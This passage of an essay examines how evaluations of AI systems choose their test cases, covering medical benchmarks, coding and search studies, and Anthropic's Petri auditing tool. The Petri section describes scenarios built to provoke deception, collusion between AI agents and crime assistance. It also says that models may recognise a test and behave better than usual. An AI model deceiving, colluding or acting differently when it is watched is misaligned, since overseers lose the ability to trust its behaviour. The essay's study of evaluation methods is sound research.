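In medicine, *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) started with a list of what medical staff do. The researchers worked with one clinician to organise tasks from a published review into 98 entries. They then surveyed 29 practising clinicians from 14 specialties, who rated the list 4.21 out of 5 for how completely it covered routine work. The clinicians also made 107 comments, and the researchers expanded the list to 121 tasks.

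The list grew by almost a quarter after the clinicians had rated it as fairly complete. Some of the 23 new entries may have come from splitting old ones rather than from finding omissions. Even so, asking for missing tasks was clearly more informative than asking for a rating. The clinicians also put 96.7% of the subcategories under the intended headings, but that only shows that the headings were clear.

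Bedi and colleagues then assembled 35 sets of tests, with at least one for each of the 22 subcategories. They call this complete coverage, but 15 subcategories have only one set. Even if each set tested two tasks that no other set did, 51 of the 121 tasks on the list would remain untested.

Bedi and colleagues cite a review which found that about 64% of evaluations of language models in healthcare concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records. Administrative work had so few tests that the researchers created new ones with Stanford's hospital system, for tasks such as scheduling and sorting referrals. The models scored lower on administration than on any other category, between 0.53 and 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.74 to 0.85 for writing clinical notes. The categories use different scoring methods, so the comparison is approximate, but it fits the pattern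 in driving, where experts may neglect ordinary situations that a learned system handles badly.

Stanford's records can't represent every hospital, and *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 medical benchmarks, lists MedHELM as English only. A good MedHELM score is therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform at a clinic that works in another language or keeps its records differently.

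Test writers may also choose cases because they are hard for current models. *HealthBench Professional* contains conversations about patient care, paperwork and research, which doctors wrote using a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The developers selected conversations for quality, representativeness and difficulty for OpenAI's latest models. Difficult cases help measure progress, but a set that favours them can't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. It may also omit cases that look easy now but become a problem after an update, as school buses did for Waymo.

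### Starting situations in safety audits

Safety researchers often want to test behaviour that ordinary users rarely provoke, such as deception or helping someone commit a crime. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing such behaviour. A researcher describes a starting situation in a few sentences. According to Anthropic, an "auditor" model then plays the other roles, sends messages to the model under test and invents the results of any tools that model uses. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different. Another model scores the conversation for bad behaviour.

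People choose the starting scenarios, and the auditor fills in most of the details. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the team choosing them spends most of its time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. The team deliberately includes strange situations and behaviour that may appear only in more capable models. It then writes drafts, removes those that seem redundant or uninformative, tries the rest on a few models and revises them after reading the resulting conversations.

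Teams sometimes try out scenarios on older models, because those misbehave more readily. This quickly shows whether a scenario can provoke misbehaviour. However, a team that relies too much on this method could discard scenarios in which only newer models would misbehave.

Version 2.0 added 70 situations, for a total of 181. They include AI agents colluding with each other and a model finding private information that could clear someone of wrongdoing. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on a "largely arbitrary" mix of situations. Suppose 20 of the 181 situations give a model a chance to deceive a user, and it does so in ten. Its overall deception rate is 5.5%. If researchers add 20 more such situations and the same model deceives the user in ten of them, its rate rises to 10%.

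Another problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic rewrote scenarios to make them more believable and added a filter that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor to be redone. With both changes, Claude models showed awareness of being tested less often, with a median reduction of 47.3%. But some models also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative. After reading the conversations, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave had become less obvious and some models missed them. A more realistic scenario can therefore be a weaker test of the behaviour it was meant to provoke.

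In Petri 3.0, Anthropic added an option to run tests with the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in real use. It also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as independent. Meridian Labs has since let users select individual built-in situations. These changes don't determine which situations belong in the set, and two teams that select different ones can't directly compare their scores.

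### Tests compared with real use

Evaluators can check all these lists against records of real use. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that people made to coding agents with 1,229 problem descriptions from two widely used coding benchmarks. About 88% of the real requests gave little more than the problem or the feature the person wanted, as in "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that brief. The rest often included details such as how to reproduce the fault.

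The study concludes that the benchmarks probably overestimate how well models do in practice. An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues makes this plausible. GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when they shortened the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. But a real user can answer a question or correct a misunderstanding, so a short first message doesn't always make the whole job harder.

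Unrealistic tests can also make a system look worse than it is. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) studied a system that finds articles in response to users' questions. More than 90% of machine-written questions seemed to need extra help from a language model, compared with only 27.8% of real questions from the same system. Real users typed about seven words, usually the key terms, which an ordinary search could match to the right article. The machine-written questions were longer and used more varied vocabulary.

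Brief requests therefore probably made tasks harder for coding agents, but they made searches easier for the search system. No general rule can correct for unrealistic wording, so a test team has to look at how people use its own system.

Neither comparison measures what experts leave out. The coding benchmarks resemble polished bug reports, and a machine wrote the artificial search questions. Both studies also compare the wording of people's requests more than the situations behind them. To measure omissions directly, experts could list a system's uses before release. Other people would then sort a random sample of later requests and count those that fit nothing on the list. Companies with enough users could do this fairly cheaply, although they would need to protect people's privacy.

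Even a complete log would underrepresent the tasks a system does badly, because people learn to stop asking for them. If a bank's assistant handles Spanish badly, Spanish-speaking customers may give up on it after one attempt, and the log will contain very little Spanish. A team that chose its tests in proportion to logged use would then hardly test Spanish.
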